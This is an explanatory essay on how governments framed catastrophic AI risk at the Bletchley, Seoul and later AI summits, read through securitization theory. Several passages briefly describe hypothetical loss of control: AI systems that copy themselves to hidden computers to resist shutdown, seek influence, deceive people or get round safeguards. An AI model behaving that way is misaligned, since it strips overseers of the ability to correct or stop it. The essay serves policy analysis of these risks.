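# Catastrophic risk at the AI summits, from Bletchley Park to Paris

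## What does it mean to frame AI as a catastrophic threat?

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, companies and researchers discuss how to govern artificial intelligence. The British government convened the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. The Paris summit in February 2025 closed with a statement on inclusion, sustainability and growth, which the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

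A government that calls AI a catastrophic danger is making a forecast, but it is also ranking AI against other public problems and suggesting that ordinary policy may not be enough. If a later government talks about jobs and investment instead, it may have revised its estimate of the danger, or it may only have changed its mind about what a summit is for. Scholars of international security have a theory of how leaders make such claims, win acceptance for them and drop them, and some have applied it to AI. The AI debate also has its own terms, which need to be clarified first.

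### Frontier AI and the harms people fear

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time. A chatbot that can write, program and answer questions about chemistry is general-purpose, unlike a system that only plays chess. Because the definition is relative, the models that qualify change over time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when delegates met at Bletchley, but newer models have long since surpassed it.

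Others have defined the frontier by danger. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that in the British debate of 2023, "frontier AI regulation" came to mean rules for the most powerful models, those that might help with cyber or biological attacks serious enough to threaten public safety. The two definitions pick out the same models only if the most capable models are also the most dangerous. The idea was practical for regulators because the computing power behind the top models was growing about fourfold a year and few companies could keep up, so a government could watch a handful of developers and leave everyone else alone. Critics replied that this would concentrate power and direct attention to speculative dangers to national security. The term still caught on. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft founded a Frontier Model Forum, and the British government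 put "frontier" in the name of its AI taskforce.

Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths, though no agreed number of deaths marks where it begins. Existential risk is the narrower possibility that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future prospects. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard definition, which covers both extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of intelligent life's potential. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be catastrophic but not existential, since the survivors could rebuild. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count as existential even if it killed no one. Diplomats can make use of these gaps, since a government may sign a text about catastrophic harm without holding any opinion on human extinction.

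Such harm could result from misuse, accident or loss of control. Misuse is deliberate, as when a terrorist group asks a model how to make a virus more contagious. An accident is unintended. For example, a power company might let an AI system run its grid, and the system might misread a surge in demand and leave half a continent without power in January. Engineers could still shut that system down and repair the fault. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues a goal its developers never intended and they can no longer correct it or switch it off, perhaps because it has copied itself to computers they do not know about.

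### How an issue becomes a matter of security

During the 1980s many scholars wanted to extend the word "security" beyond military matters to cover poverty, pollution or migration. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver (1995) thought they should ask what leaders do when they call something a security problem, rather than which problems really are security problems. He drew on the idea from the philosophy of language that some utterances are acts. A person who says "I promise", for example, has thereby made a promise. Wæver argued that when a state's representative calls an issue a matter of "security", that person moves it into a special category and claims a right to use whatever means will block the threat. He called this process securitization. With Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde, he developed it into a full theory in *Security: A New Framework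 for Analysis* (1998), and the approach became known as the Copenhagen School.

In the theory, an actor, usually someone with authority, first presents a development as a threat to the survival of a referent object, meaning whatever needs protecting, such as a nation or humanity. The actor then asks for extraordinary measures, such as emergency money, secrecy or the suspension of normal rules. So far this is only a securitizing move. An audience, meaning those whose agreement the actor needs, must still accept or reject the claim. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, quote the 1998 book on this point: "the issue is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such". E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, written for students, explains that if the audience rejects the claim, the securitization has failed and there has been only a securitizing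 move.

To securitize an issue is to persuade others to treat it as an emergency, whether or not the danger is real. A comet on course for Earth would stay outside security politics until somebody did this. George W. Bush persuaded most Americans that Saddam Hussein held a ready stock of weapons of mass destruction, and the stock did not exist. Saying that a government securitized AI therefore leaves open whether the risk is real and whether the alarm was sensible.

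The theory is weakest in its account of the audience. In 1995 Wæver wrote that something is a security problem when elites declare it to be so, which leaves the audience little role. The later version lets the audience reject the claim but does not make clear how it would do so. Some researchers treat a change in policy as the sign of acceptance, though policies change by degrees. There may also be several audiences. Balzacq and colleagues cite a study of the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003, in which Tony Blair failed to win over public opinion but still obtained Parliament's formal agreement. At summits it is even harder to tell who the audience is and whether it has accepted the claim, because the delegates, their parliaments, the AI companies and the public could all be audiences, and a signed declaration need not commit any of them to spend money.

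How much a speaker must say to make a securitizing move is also debatable. In *Securitizing HIV/AIDS*, Lo (2018) searched Chinese official speeches and documents for three elements: an existential threat, a danger to the survival of the state or its people, and a call for urgent new measures. A text qualified if it contained any one of them. Almost every grave speech about AI meets that test, but far fewer would qualify if all three elements were required.

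Wæver himself had doubts about spreading the language of security, because it evokes enemies and defence, puts the state in charge, and can help power holders take control of an issue. His slogan was "less security, more politics". He also noticed that environmental damage fits this language poorly, because security has traditionally concerned a contest of wills and pollution has no will. Among the AI harms, a terrorist using a chatbot involves a conventional enemy, but a power grid failure does not. Philosophers disagree about whether a runaway AI system would have a will in this sense.

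### A worked example: Ebola in 2014

The West African Ebola epidemic is an example of the sequence ending in a vote. On 18 September 2014, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon addressed the Security Council. The United Nations' official record, *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014), reports his argument that cases were doubling every three weeks and that the crisis now had political and security dimensions as well as medical ones. Ban was the actor and the epidemic was the threat. The referent object was partly the population and partly the stability of Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea, whose presidents had written to ask for help. The resolution used a broader referent object, "international peace and security", the phrase on which the Council's special powers rest.

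Ban then asked for extraordinary measures. He said the crisis needed action on a scale "unprecedented for an emergency" and that the response had to grow about twentyfold, and he announced a dedicated United Nations mission to fight the disease. The Council, his audience, adopted the resolution unanimously. According to the American delegate, 130 countries had co-sponsored it, more than any previous resolution. If the Council had rejected it and told the World Health Organization to carry on as usual, Ban's speech would have been only a securitizing move.

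The same delegate warned that all this concern would achieve nothing without far more help, and some help did come. President Obama had pledged 3,000 troops for Liberia in the middle of that month, and by the end of the year Congress had agreed $5.4 billion in emergency funding. *Between Securitisation and Neglect* reports that this was more than Congress had given to fight any earlier emerging disease. The case still fits the theory imperfectly. The Council backed some exceptional measures but opposed others, calling on governments to lift the travel and border restrictions they had imposed out of fear of the virus. Ebola also threatened to destabilize three states, but not to end their existence.

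### Larger, calmer and slower versions

Macrosecuritization is securitization on a scale above the state, for example with all of humanity as the referent object (the thing said to be threatened). Buzan and Wæver introduced the idea in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009) because securitization theory had dealt mainly with states and similar groups, which easily see one another as threats. Claims about threats to the whole world have more trouble finding an audience, because there is no world parliament to accept them.

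Desecuritization means moving an issue out of the language and procedures of security. *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (Hansen, 2011) distinguishes four forms of it and quotes the Copenhagen School's description of a shift "out of emergency mode" and into normal political bargaining. Ebola made this shift in July 2015, when the United Nations closed its emergency mission and left the World Health Organization to lead the response.

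Riskification means treating an issue as a long-term risk to be managed by precaution rather than as an imminent threat to be defeated. Corry (2012) proposed the term in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, an article on climate politics. Hobson and Corry explain that a threat leads directly to harm, whereas a risk lies in conditions that make future harm possible and call for steady precaution more than for emergency powers.

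AI researchers say "existential risk" where security theorists would often say "existential threat", and this difference matters when reading the documents of 2023.

### How talk of extinction reached governments

For most of the 2010s, warnings about advanced AI had little connection to British AI policy. The physicist Stephen Hawking said in 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and Bostrom published *Superintelligence* the same year. A House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines in 2018 and concluded that the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane". It also suggested that Britain host a global summit on the ethics of AI by the end of 2019, but nothing came of this at the time. In 2019 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, warned the United Nations General Assembly about "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future", but no policy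 followed directly from the speech. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the 2021 national AI strategy concentrated on bias, transparency and jobs, and left catastrophic risks to a section near the end.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few weeks after Rishi Sunak became prime minister, and by early 2023 it had 100 million monthly users. In a white paper of March 2023, Sunak's government still called it "premature" to regulate the underlying models. Around the same time the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking developers for a six-month pause in training any model larger than GPT-4. The signatories included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the British technology investor Ian Hogarth.

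In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak, discussed how severe the existential risk from AI was, and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Hobson and Corry point to a *Guardian* report of 25 May that the prime minister's office had acknowledged an "existential" risk from AI for the first time. Five days later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The same three company heads signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, who had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. The British government had already used the word "existential" before this statement, which is often remembered as the moment the idea reached governments.

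The sentence is an odd securitizing move by the theory's standards. Its referent object is humanity, which puts it on the macro scale, and the threat could hardly be larger. Several of the actors were running the companies that built the technology they were warning about. The sentence also includes no specific measure, so readers have to infer what governments should do from the phrase "global priority" and the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. The March letter had called for a pause, which no government imposed. A statement with no specific demand was easier to sign, and probably easier for a prime minister to agree with.

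Hobson and Corry, writing that August, also objected to making "humanity" the referent object, the thing to be protected. They warned that the term is never neutral, because somebody has to define humanity and decide how to protect it, and the powerful may pass off their own interests as everyone's. This concern applied to some extent to the summit, which the heads of three AI companies had urged the host to hold, although the Lords committee had wanted a summit five years earlier for quite different reasons.

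Sunak announced the summit in June 2023. He wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation", and his motives included national standing as well as fear. His government had already promised £100 million to a taskforce on AI models, partly to give the country "sovereign capabilities". It then shifted the taskforce's focus to safety and put Hogarth in charge. Around the time of the summit, the taskforce became the first AI safety institute, a government-backed organisation that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Other countries set up their own institutes, and several institutes have since changed their names.

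Sunak's government accepted the claim about the danger but responded with mild measures, namely a conference, a testing body and some money. Shortly before the summit, he told an audience at the Royal Society in London that AI companies should not be "marking their own homework", but also that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". Under a strict reading of the theory, this falls short of securitization, which requires extraordinary measures. Under a looser reading, a head of government who takes up talk of existential risk and calls other states together over it has largely securitized the issue.

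The participants at Bletchley agreed to make the summit the first of a series. It remains the only one with "safety" in its official name.

| Date | Host | Official name | Main document |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration |
| May 2024 | South Korea (Seoul), with the United Kingdom | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration |
| February 2025 | France (Paris), with India | AI Action Summit | Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
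| February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | India AI Impact Summit | New Delhi Declaration |

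## What did governments agree about catastrophic risk at Bletchley Park?

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, a week before the summit, Rishi Sunak (2023) told the Royal Society that countries had no shared understanding of the risks they faced. He promised to push hard for the first international statement about them. On the summit's opening day, 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed such a statement, the Bletchley Declaration. The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Nigeria. New Zealand added its name a year later.

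People mostly remember the Declaration for its warning of catastrophic harm, which is one sentence in a text of ten paragraphs. How much the governments agreed depends on the words around that sentence and on what they promised to do next.

### The wording of the warning

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and then lists areas of daily life where AI is already used, such as housing, employment and justice. The governments acknowledge familiar problems in those areas, including bias, threats to privacy and deceptive content. They discuss frontier AI only from the fourth paragraph. Their definition covers the leading general-purpose models and some narrow systems that could cause harm, so it could include, for example, a model trained only on biological data.

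In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments name deliberate misuse as a danger, along with "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Researchers use "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to do what people intend. The governments' phrase is broad enough to cover both a system that copies itself to other computers and resists shutdown and a customer-service bot that misreads its instructions. They are "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems that amplify disinformation. They warn that "there is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", arising from the models' "most significant capabilities".

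The Bletchley Declaration does not contain the words "extinction", "existential" or "superintelligence". It also does not define a catastrophe, estimate how likely one is or give a date by which one might happen. These omissions allowed governments with very different fears to sign it.

In the Declaration, the governments affirm the urgency of "addressing" bias, privacy and the other everyday harms. For catastrophic harm, they call it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the risks and of possible responses. Read literally, the Declaration calls for action on everyday harms and rapid study of catastrophic ones. The drafters may not have intended this difference, but it makes sense for governments that had no common view of how likely a catastrophe was.

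An earlier British draft was blunter. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported on a version dated 16 October that was already circulating among the invited governments.

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | "significant, even catastrophic" | "serious, even catastrophic" |
| Its source | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
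| Loss of control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| What leading developers build | "potentially dangerous" capabilities | "potentially harmful" systems |

The biggest change was to the language on loss of control. The draft described AI systems that might seek power, but the final text could be read as describing a technical fault. The final text kept "catastrophic" but dropped every "dangerous" from these passages. The British press release of the same day, the UK Government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), still used "potentially dangerous", perhaps only because a press officer was working from an old version.

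It is unclear who asked for the softer language. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had represented Sunak in the preparations, appeared before MPs on 8 November. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he would not discuss the negotiations in detail, but while explaining how the British had found common ground with China, he said they had "obviously" had to keep the text fairly high-level.

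### What the signatories undertook to do

After this warning, the governments committed to building a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and developing risk-based policies at home, including tools for safety testing and more openness from companies. They also committed to supporting an international network of research on frontier AI safety and meeting again in 2024.

None of this committed a government to a particular policy. On frontier risks, the signatories resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", where "as appropriate" qualifies only "act". The word "appropriate" occurs nine times. Governments are to make their "respective" policies, and their approaches may differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", a phrase that occurs twice. Governments should also consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, which ministers who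 dislike regulation can quote in their support.

The signatories could continue their existing policies unchanged and still say that they were honouring the Declaration. The European Union was negotiating a binding AI Act. The United States relied on voluntary promises from companies and an executive order that President Biden had issued two days earlier. Britain had a white paper and a presumption against new laws, while China already had controls that Clifford considered much more stringent than anything in the West. The research network could also consist partly of existing collaborations. The governments gave frontier developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety but only encouraged them to be open about their plans. They set no budget or penalties, and the only date they gave was the year of the next meeting.

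The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists several stronger measures that participants agreed to discuss again at later summits. One was to presume that models, at least those above some threshold of capability, are dangerous until their developers prove otherwise. Others were to put the companies' voluntary commitments into law, to let governments test models during training, and to require an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure.

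The summit's most direct discussion of existential risk took place at a roundtable on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a collection of notes from the first day's roundtables, records the view that current models posed no existential risk. It also records that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that escaped human control, but that there was too little evidence to rule this out for future models. The notes raise "potentially even a pause in" some aspects of frontier AI development; an open letter had demanded a pause eight months earlier. Britain published the notes as chair of the summit and not as its own policy, and no other country had to put its name to them. The text that everybody signed did not use the language of existential risk.

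A smaller group produced more practical results on the second day. In the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models before and after release. Matt Warman, a Conservative MP and former digital minister, told PoliticsHome that this agreement was "much deeper" and all about national security. It also let governments limit their commitment, since they planned to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances". All the countries present, including China, backed a report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the state of the science. It later became the International AI Safety Report.

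### Why the American and Chinese signatures mattered

The United States and China were the two main developers of frontier models, so a statement about frontier AI without either of them would have left out much of its subject. If a model helped someone make a pathogen, the harm would not be confined to the country that built the model. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, argued in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that no set of AI principles would deserve to be called global without China's signature. He also argued that excluding China would not slow its development of AI.

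The timing made the two signatures harder to get. On 17 October, two weeks before the summit, the Biden administration tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. According to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), President Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative the next day, objecting to "unilateral coercive measures". China's attendance was still uncertain two days before the summit.

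At home, Sunak also had to defend the invitation to China. His predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to him that she was "deeply disturbed" by it. As The Independent reported, she argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and that "no reasonable person" would expect it to honour anything agreed at such a summit. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, thought engaging with China made Britain look weak. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, replied in HuffPost UK's *China invited to UK AI summit despite Commons spy row* that Britain could not protect its public from AI while excluding one of the leading AI nations. Sunak argued similarly at the Royal Society that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading powers. As Chatham House explained, he also wanted a Chinese delegation to make the event look more important because several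 G7 leaders were staying away.

By the end of the summit, Sunak felt vindicated about inviting China. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) recalled that some people had opposed the invitation and others had said he could never get an agreement with China. "Both were wrong," he said. China did sign the Declaration, but Truss's doubts about compliance were never tested, because the Declaration contains hardly anything that China or any other signatory could be shown to have broken.

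Analysts differed on how much the signatures showed about relations between the United States and China. The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, spoke from the same stage, and both called for cooperation. But Wu also said, according to NDTV, that countries of any size "have equal rights to develop and use AI". Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took a similar passage as a complaint about the chip controls. In *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall and Gordon, 2023), he said that the United States had declared "something close to economic war" on China and that nobody should mistake the summit for a reconciliation. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative was more hopeful, pointing out that the United States and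 the Soviet Union had agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons while remaining enemies.

It is also hard to know whether the Chinese government shared the fear or simply saw an advantage in attending. A few days before the summit, several Chinese academics, including the eminent computer scientist Andrew Yao, had co-written a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel suspected they had cleared it with officials first. That could mean the officials were worried too, but he also thought China might be using safety talks to gain time for its own developers.

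The broad group could agree that AI might cause a catastrophe, but only allies were ready to look for dangerous capabilities together. China was not part of the testing agreement. Clifford told MPs that this had been the plan from early on and did not reflect a disagreement. He said that Chinese companies did not serve customers outside China and Western companies did not serve customers inside it, so they were in "two separate universes". He added that such intrusive testing required shared values and a history of security cooperation. The second reason is more convincing, because it hardly matters where a company's customers live if the danger is an engineered virus.

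### How Sunak and Harris described the danger

Sunak had been far more explicit in his own speech at the Royal Society than he could be in a joint text. He started with chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyber-attacks and fraud. He then said that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI "completely", through what some call superintelligence, and read out the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction. Almost immediately, he told people not to lose sleep over it, said he did not want to be alarmist, and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen.

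Sunak argued that a leader should act on an unlikely danger if the consequences would be bad enough, especially when many AI developers are themselves worried. That is a reasonable way to think about rare disasters, but it is awkward to explain in a speech. Martin thought this was the one area where Sunak's messaging faltered, and enjoyed a newspaper headline about the prime minister warning against alarmism while comparing AI to nuclear war.

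At the end of the summit, Sunak listed the risks that delegates had examined, from bias to "losing control of AI completely", and said that countries had published a statement about "all those risks". This went further than the Declaration. On loss of control, it has only the phrase about issues of control, which is much weaker.

Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, gave a rival account on 1 November at the United States embassy in London. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) began with cyber-attacks on a new scale and AI-designed bioweapons that could endanger millions of lives. She said that people often called these threats existential because they could endanger humanity's existence, and that they were "without question" profound. But she said other threats were already causing harm and, to many people, "also feel existential".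 Her examples were a pensioner who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake images, and a young father in prison because a facial recognition system was biased. She concluded that AI safety had to cover the "full spectrum" of risk.

None of these cases is existential in the technical sense, as Harris surely knew. She was stretching the word so that the people most worried about extinction could not keep it for themselves. A roundtable on AI and society did the same that day when it concluded that AI posed "an existential threat to democracy" and to human rights. Both catastrophes in Harris's speech involved people misusing AI. Unlike Sunak, she did not mention a system that escapes human control, but she also never suggested, as he did, that the extreme threats were unlikely.

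This left her speech open to opposite readings. Martin thought she had managed the tension "a little more deftly" than Sunak and had made clear that Washington cared most about practical risks. Daniel Castro, in *Jumping on the Bletchley Declaration’s Existential AI Risk Bandwagon Hurts the US and AI*, took the speech as a blunt warning of human extinction with none of Sunak's caveats. He quoted her on threats to "the very existence of humanity" but left out that she then turned to present harms, which were the main point of that part of the speech.

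### Did extreme risks crowd out present ones?

Others had been making Harris's complaint more bluntly for weeks. On 30 October more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners, including Amnesty International, Mozilla and Britain's Trades Union Congress, published an open letter to Sunak. They described the summit as a "closed door event" that was "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). The harms they cited were an algorithm that fires a worker, a lender that profiles applicants by postcode, and police forces that use discredited predictive software. They also complained that the companies behind frontier models were helping to write the rules for them.

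The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had made the case more analytically in September. Davies and Birtwistle (2023), in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, argued that if governments defined AI safety mainly by extreme risks, every existing system would fall outside international governance. They also doubted that danger simply grows with capability. An old, unimpressive model can do a lot of damage if, for example, an employer uses it to sift job applications without testing it first.

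The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), which set out the event's scope, said the summit would concentrate on misuse and loss of control because these needed an urgent international conversation. It said misinformation, bias and mass automation mattered too, but other bodies were already dealing with them, including the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI (a group of mostly wealthy democracies). The summit was meant to complement this work rather than repeat it.

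The government's case had some merit. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, confirms that the existing forums either dealt mainly with other aspects of AI or consisted of advanced economies. Nine of the countries at Bletchley, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, belonged to none of the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership. No other forum brought such countries together with the United States to discuss frontier risks. But their absence from the existing groups also weakens the government's case. Kenya, for example, could not easily raise its worries about bias or job losses in those three groups, although the United Nations and UNESCO were open to it.

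The answer also did not address the complaint about who attended. The organisers had limited the event to about 100 participants, though around 150 came. According to CSIS, most of the civil-society groups in town met separately at the British Library because they were not invited.

By November the agenda was broader than the scope paper had implied. The summit included a roundtable on AI's effects on society, Clifford told MPs that he considered bias a safety risk, and the Declaration includes a paragraph on everyday harms. The criticism that the summit was too narrow therefore fits its plans and guest list better than the Declaration. Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, objected to the Declaration for a different reason. They suspected that so many countries could agree more easily on nebulous long-term risks than on copyright or election disinformation.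 A government concedes very little by joining a warning about a future catastrophe, but it may have to give something up to accept a rule on facial recognition.

Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms is partly an empirical question. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, cites a study by Hoes and Gilardi in which stories about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. This counts against the simplest version of the argument, which assumes that people who worry more about one thing must worry less about another. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds gaps in another version, which says that talk of existential risk feeds hype and investment and so distracts from real problems. The investment may have come before the fear, since ChatGPT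 attracted the money and the faster development then made people more afraid. Even if the talk did increase investment, it would not follow that anyone neglected present harms as a result.

Neither point shows what happens inside governments, where ministers' time and money are limited. Martin offered a precedent from his own field. He wrote that a decade or two earlier, governments had worried in good faith about a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, and had given less attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals and spies steal data on an industrial scale. He still supported the summit, and thought that even the wildest optimist would accept some monitoring of existential risk. One precedent cannot show that AI will follow the same course, but his example is about institutions, so it addresses the critics' real concern more directly than a study of public opinion can.

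Castro's complaint was almost the opposite of the open letter's. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, he worried that fear would slow AI down. He argued that governments, above all the United States, had legitimized a speculative belief in existential risk by signing the Declaration, and that policymakers would hesitate to fund a technology that might bring catastrophe closer. The Declaration does not mention existential risk, so this criticism fits the speeches better than the text. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had used the word "existential" in her opening remarks. Castro's point that no summit of similar rank had ever been held on how AI could improve health, education or sustainability was stronger. He hoped that South Korea and France, the next hosts, would consider how to speed up innovation and adoption.

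## Did the Seoul summit strengthen or dilute the agenda?

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-chaired the second summit, held in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after Bletchley. According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, it was a partly virtual mini summit. It still produced four documents, and whether it strengthened or diluted the agenda depends a good deal on which of them one reads.

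| Document | Date | Who agreed to it | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | General principles for AI |
| Seoul Statement of Intent | 21 May | The same leaders | Cooperation on the science of AI safety |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May | 16 companies | How developers handle severe risks |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Actions on safety, innovation and inclusivity |

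### The leaders' wider agenda

The Seoul Declaration is the best evidence for dilution. In it, the leaders call safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and say that international discussions should cover all three. They refer to a "broad range of risks" but name no way that frontier AI could cause mass harm. They leave out biotechnology, cybersecurity and human control, which all feature in the Bletchley Declaration. They mention frontier AI in only one sentence, where they recognize the "particular responsibility" of its developers, which the Bletchley Declaration had called "particularly strong".

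The word "catastrophic" does not appear in any of the three government texts, which are all in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders did mention gender diversity, the environment and the gap between rich and poor countries in access to technology. They also looked forward to the next meeting, which France had already named the AI Action Summit.

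The sharp fall from 28 signatory countries to ten is a poor measure of whether the agenda was diluted. The ten were the G7 members plus Australia, South Korea and Singapore, the same countries that had agreed at Bletchley to test models with the companies, so this inner group had not shrunk. The ministers' statement, signed by 27 countries, is a fairer comparison with the Bletchley Declaration. Mexico was a new signatory, but Brazil and China, which had both endorsed the Bletchley text, did not sign.

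China's absence from the Seoul agreements was the more serious loss. Its representatives attended the ministers' session in person and joined the discussion, but MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that China was not part of the agreements. Sunak had treated China's signature at Bletchley in November as his vindication, and six months later his government could not get another. Beijing seems not to have explained its decision publicly. Ritchie and colleagues note that China did not rule out taking part in future, and it had not abandoned the summits, since it signed the Paris statement the next year.

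The two hosts described the result differently. In a UK government press release from the last day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called the result the start of "Phase Two of our AI Safety agenda", describing a safety programme that had moved on to practical work. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, treated safety as one of three aims, saying in the same release that the participants had established safety, innovation and inclusion as the goals of AI governance.

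The Seoul summit widened the agenda without necessarily weakening it. The ministers there echoed Kamala Harris's call for AI safety to cover the "full spectrum" of risk. Anyone who agreed with her, or with the campaigners who thought Bletchley too speculative, could see Seoul as a correction. The ministers also gave safety more space than their other two goals, with six numbered paragraphs compared with four on innovation and three on inclusivity.

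The leaders' second text, the Statement of Intent, dealt only with safety. It declared a "shared ambition" to build an international network for AI safety science, in which AI safety institutes would share information about models and coordinate their methods. The network first met that November, in San Francisco. But the institutes were modest. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese ones had no regulatory powers. The American institute had $10 million for 2024–25, and the British one had about £100 million to last until 2030.

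### What the ministers meant by "severe risks"

The Ministerial Statement is the best evidence that Seoul strengthened the agenda. The ministers recognized that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. At Bletchley, governments had said only that they were especially concerned about biotechnology, a much vaguer concern.

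The other severe risk they described was a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". A model might do this by getting around its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human permission. Unlike the vaguer Bletchley phrase "issues of control", this wording excludes ordinary malfunctions and clearly includes a system that copies itself to another server to avoid being shut down. The word "propensity" is important because it covers what a system tends to do as well as what it can do.

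Governments went further at Seoul than at Bletchley in describing loss of control in a joint text. The final Bletchley text omitted the British draft's warning about AI systems that seek influence. In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, accepted language at least as explicit as that warning.

The definition still has gaps. The ministers described how severe harm might come about but not how large it would have to be. A model that helped a lone attacker make enough nerve agent to kill ten people would qualify, although few people would call that a catastrophe. The definition also omits cyber-attacks, one of the two special concerns at Bletchley. The weapons clause covers only "non-state actors", so it excludes a government that uses AI to improve its own arsenal, perhaps because governments wrote the text.

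The ministers then planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds at which risks would be severe without appropriate safeguards, and to define the model capabilities that could pose such risks. They made this plan "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France, which opened less than nine months later. The Bletchley Declaration had set no such deadline.

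The promise was still very cautious. A government could have honoured it by circulating a discussion paper, and the ministers did not name a lead country, a budget or a body to do the drafting. The British press release made it sound firmer, announcing that countries had agreed for the first time to develop "shared risk thresholds". Computer Weekly's headline, *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*, went further, though the article acknowledged that the statement "lacked specificity".

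### How a risk threshold works

A threshold is a point, set in advance, above which a developer must take further precautions. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a risk threshold as one that combines the probability of a harm with its severity. In aviation, for example, American regulators require the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely to be below one in a billion per flight-hour (OECD, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*).

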